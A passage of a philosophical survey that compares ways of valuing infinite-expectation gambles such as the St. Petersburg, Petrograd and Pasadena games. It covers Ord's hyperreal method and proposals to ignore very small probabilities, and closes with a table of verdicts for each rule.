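His value for the St. Petersburg game is infinite but smaller than any positive real multiple of ω. A chance p of playing the game is worth p times as much, so an agent can distinguish a half chance of playing from the game itself. But any positive real probability of an outcome worth ω, such as an endless life with one unit of good a day, is better than a guaranteed play of the game.

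Adding by utility level does poorly on the first test. The table shows the running totals for St. Petersburg and Petrograd at several levels:

| Levels added up to | St. Petersburg | Petrograd |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 3 | 2.75 |
| 9 | 3 | 3.875 |
| 15 | 3 | 3.875 |
| 16 | 4 | 3.875 |
| 17 | 4 | 4.9375 |

Petrograd's running total is usually higher, but St. Petersburg's is briefly higher at each power of two, where its next prize has entered the sum and Petrograd's slightly larger prize has not. If the powers of two are a large set under the ultrafilter, St. Petersburg has the higher value, although it pays less in every state. Ord accepts a comparison only if it holds on every ultrafilter, so on this method he can't say that Petrograd is better. The independent tickets have the same totals, so the same problem arises for them. Altadena is better than Pasadena by an amount infinitesimally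 close to 1, because the terms near the boundary shrink to zero.

Ord recognises that his method handles shifts and changes of scale badly, and suggests instead sorting outcomes from worst to best and adding across probabilities. This fixes the comparison between Petrograd and St. Petersburg, since Petrograd is ahead by 1 at every point. He hopes the resulting value will be proportional to both utilities and probabilities, but the doubled-ticket argument shows that no method can achieve both if it also gives the same value to gambles with the same chances of the same outcomes. With sorting, the doubled ticket is worth twice as much as the original, but a half chance of the doubled ticket is worth 1 less than half that ticket's value.

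Ord's value also conflicts with Russell and Isaacs's argument that no sure outcome is exactly as good as the ticket. An endless life with one unit of good on days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and nothing on other days, has the same hyperreal value as the ticket. An agent who follows these values would be willing to exchange the life for the ticket, although the life is better than every prize the ticket could yield.

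Ord's best guess is that we should give up the principle that a gamble can't be as good as something better than all its outcomes. He also considers denying that any sure outcome can have an infinite value this small, which would rank the ticket above every finite outcome and below every infinite one. But he needs such values for endless streams in which good things become ever rarer. Giving up the principle about gambles is a more serious concession than giving up the Countable Sure Thing Principle, because the exchange violates ordinary statewise dominance.

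### Ignoring very small probabilities

Some philosophers, including Nicholas Smith, would set very small probabilities to zero, however much utility is at stake. Suppose an agent ignores chances below one in a thousand and scales up the remaining probabilities so they add up to 1. In the St. Petersburg game, she counts only the first nine tosses, so she values the game at 9 × 512/511, or about 9.02. Petrograd is worth 1 more. Pasadena is worth about 0.75 and Altadena about 1.75. If she values the independent tickets separately, the sweetened one is also worth 1 more.

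These values depend on how she divides up the possibilities. Suppose she describes each state by the results of both independent coins, although only one affects the ticket she is considering. A state in which the coins first land heads on tosses m and n has probability 1/2ᵐ⁺ⁿ, so she ignores every state in which m + n exceeds 9. The value of an ordinary ticket then falls from about 9.02 to about 7.14. She would therefore exchange the ticket for a sure 8 if she described the states by both coins, but not if she described them only by the coin that affects the ticket.

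She could avoid this by grouping all states with the same payoff before applying the threshold. But small differences between payoffs would then matter too much. If we divide the chance of a large prize into parts with probabilities below the threshold and add a different bonus to each, every payoff improves. Yet she considers the ticket worthless because she ignores every part, like the agent who drew one of ten gambles at random. If payoffs can take any value in a range, each exact payoff may have probability zero, and she would ignore them all.

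In a more careful version, the agent ignores only the extreme ends of a gamble. She disregards the best outcomes if the total chance of doing that well is below the threshold, and does the same with the worst outcomes. Dividing an event no longer changes her choice. But she considers two tickets equally good even if one pays a million units more when heads first comes after toss 20 and the same otherwise, which violates dominance.

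Small risks also add up over time. Suppose someone repeatedly takes a trip that carries a one-in-2,000 chance of death. She ignores the risk each time she decides whether to go, but over 2,000 trips her chance of dying is 63%. If she had considered all the trips together, she would have taken the risk into account.

Martin Smith and Frank Hong offer a different reason for ignoring remote possibilities. They hold that whatever an agent knows has probability 1, and that she always knows some limits on the utility at stake. On this view, she may know in advance that a fair coin won't land tails 100 times in a row, so that outcome has probability zero rather than 1/2¹⁰⁰. Goodsell replies that seeing heads on the third toss would still make her more certain that the coin won't land tails 100 times in a row.

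He also asks what she knows about where a dart will land. Either she is certain that it will hit one of finitely many points, which is hard to believe, or infinitely many separate regions each have a positive chance of being hit. In the second case, a gamble that pays 1/p if the dart lands in a region with probability p has infinite expected utility, because each region contributes 1. To rule this gamble out, Smith and Hong would need to show that nobody could face it, and her knowledge of darts doesn't show that.

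### Verdicts

The table assumes that the agent ignores small probabilities by grouping equal payoffs, and that Ord's method adds by utility level. "Better" describes the option with the extra unit.

| Rule | Petrograd and St. Petersburg | Altadena and Pasadena | Independent tickets | Complete? | Respects dominance? | Agrees with expected utility for simple gambles? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
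| Relative expectation | Better by 1 | Better by 1 | No verdict | No | Statewise only | Yes |
| Weak expectation | No verdict | Better by 1 | No verdict | No | Not always: it can't rank Petrograd above St. Petersburg | Yes |
| Lauwers and Vallentyne | Better by 1 | Better by 1 | No single value for the difference | No | Statewise only | Yes |
| Meacham's sorting | Better by 1 | Better by 1 | Better by 1 | No | Yes, including stochastic dominance | Yes |
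| Stochastic dominance alone | Better | Better | Better | No | Yes | Never contradicts it, but leaves many simple gambles unranked |
| Decision Theory Unbound | Better | Better | Better | Yes, but the axioms don't determine every preference | Yes, including stochastic dominance | Yes |
| Hyperreal expectation | Depends on the ultrafilter | Better by about 1 | Depends on the ultrafilter | Only with a fixed ultrafilter | No | Yes |
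| Ignoring small probabilities | Better by 1 | Better by 1 | Better by 1 | No: some gambles have no outcome above the threshold | No | No |
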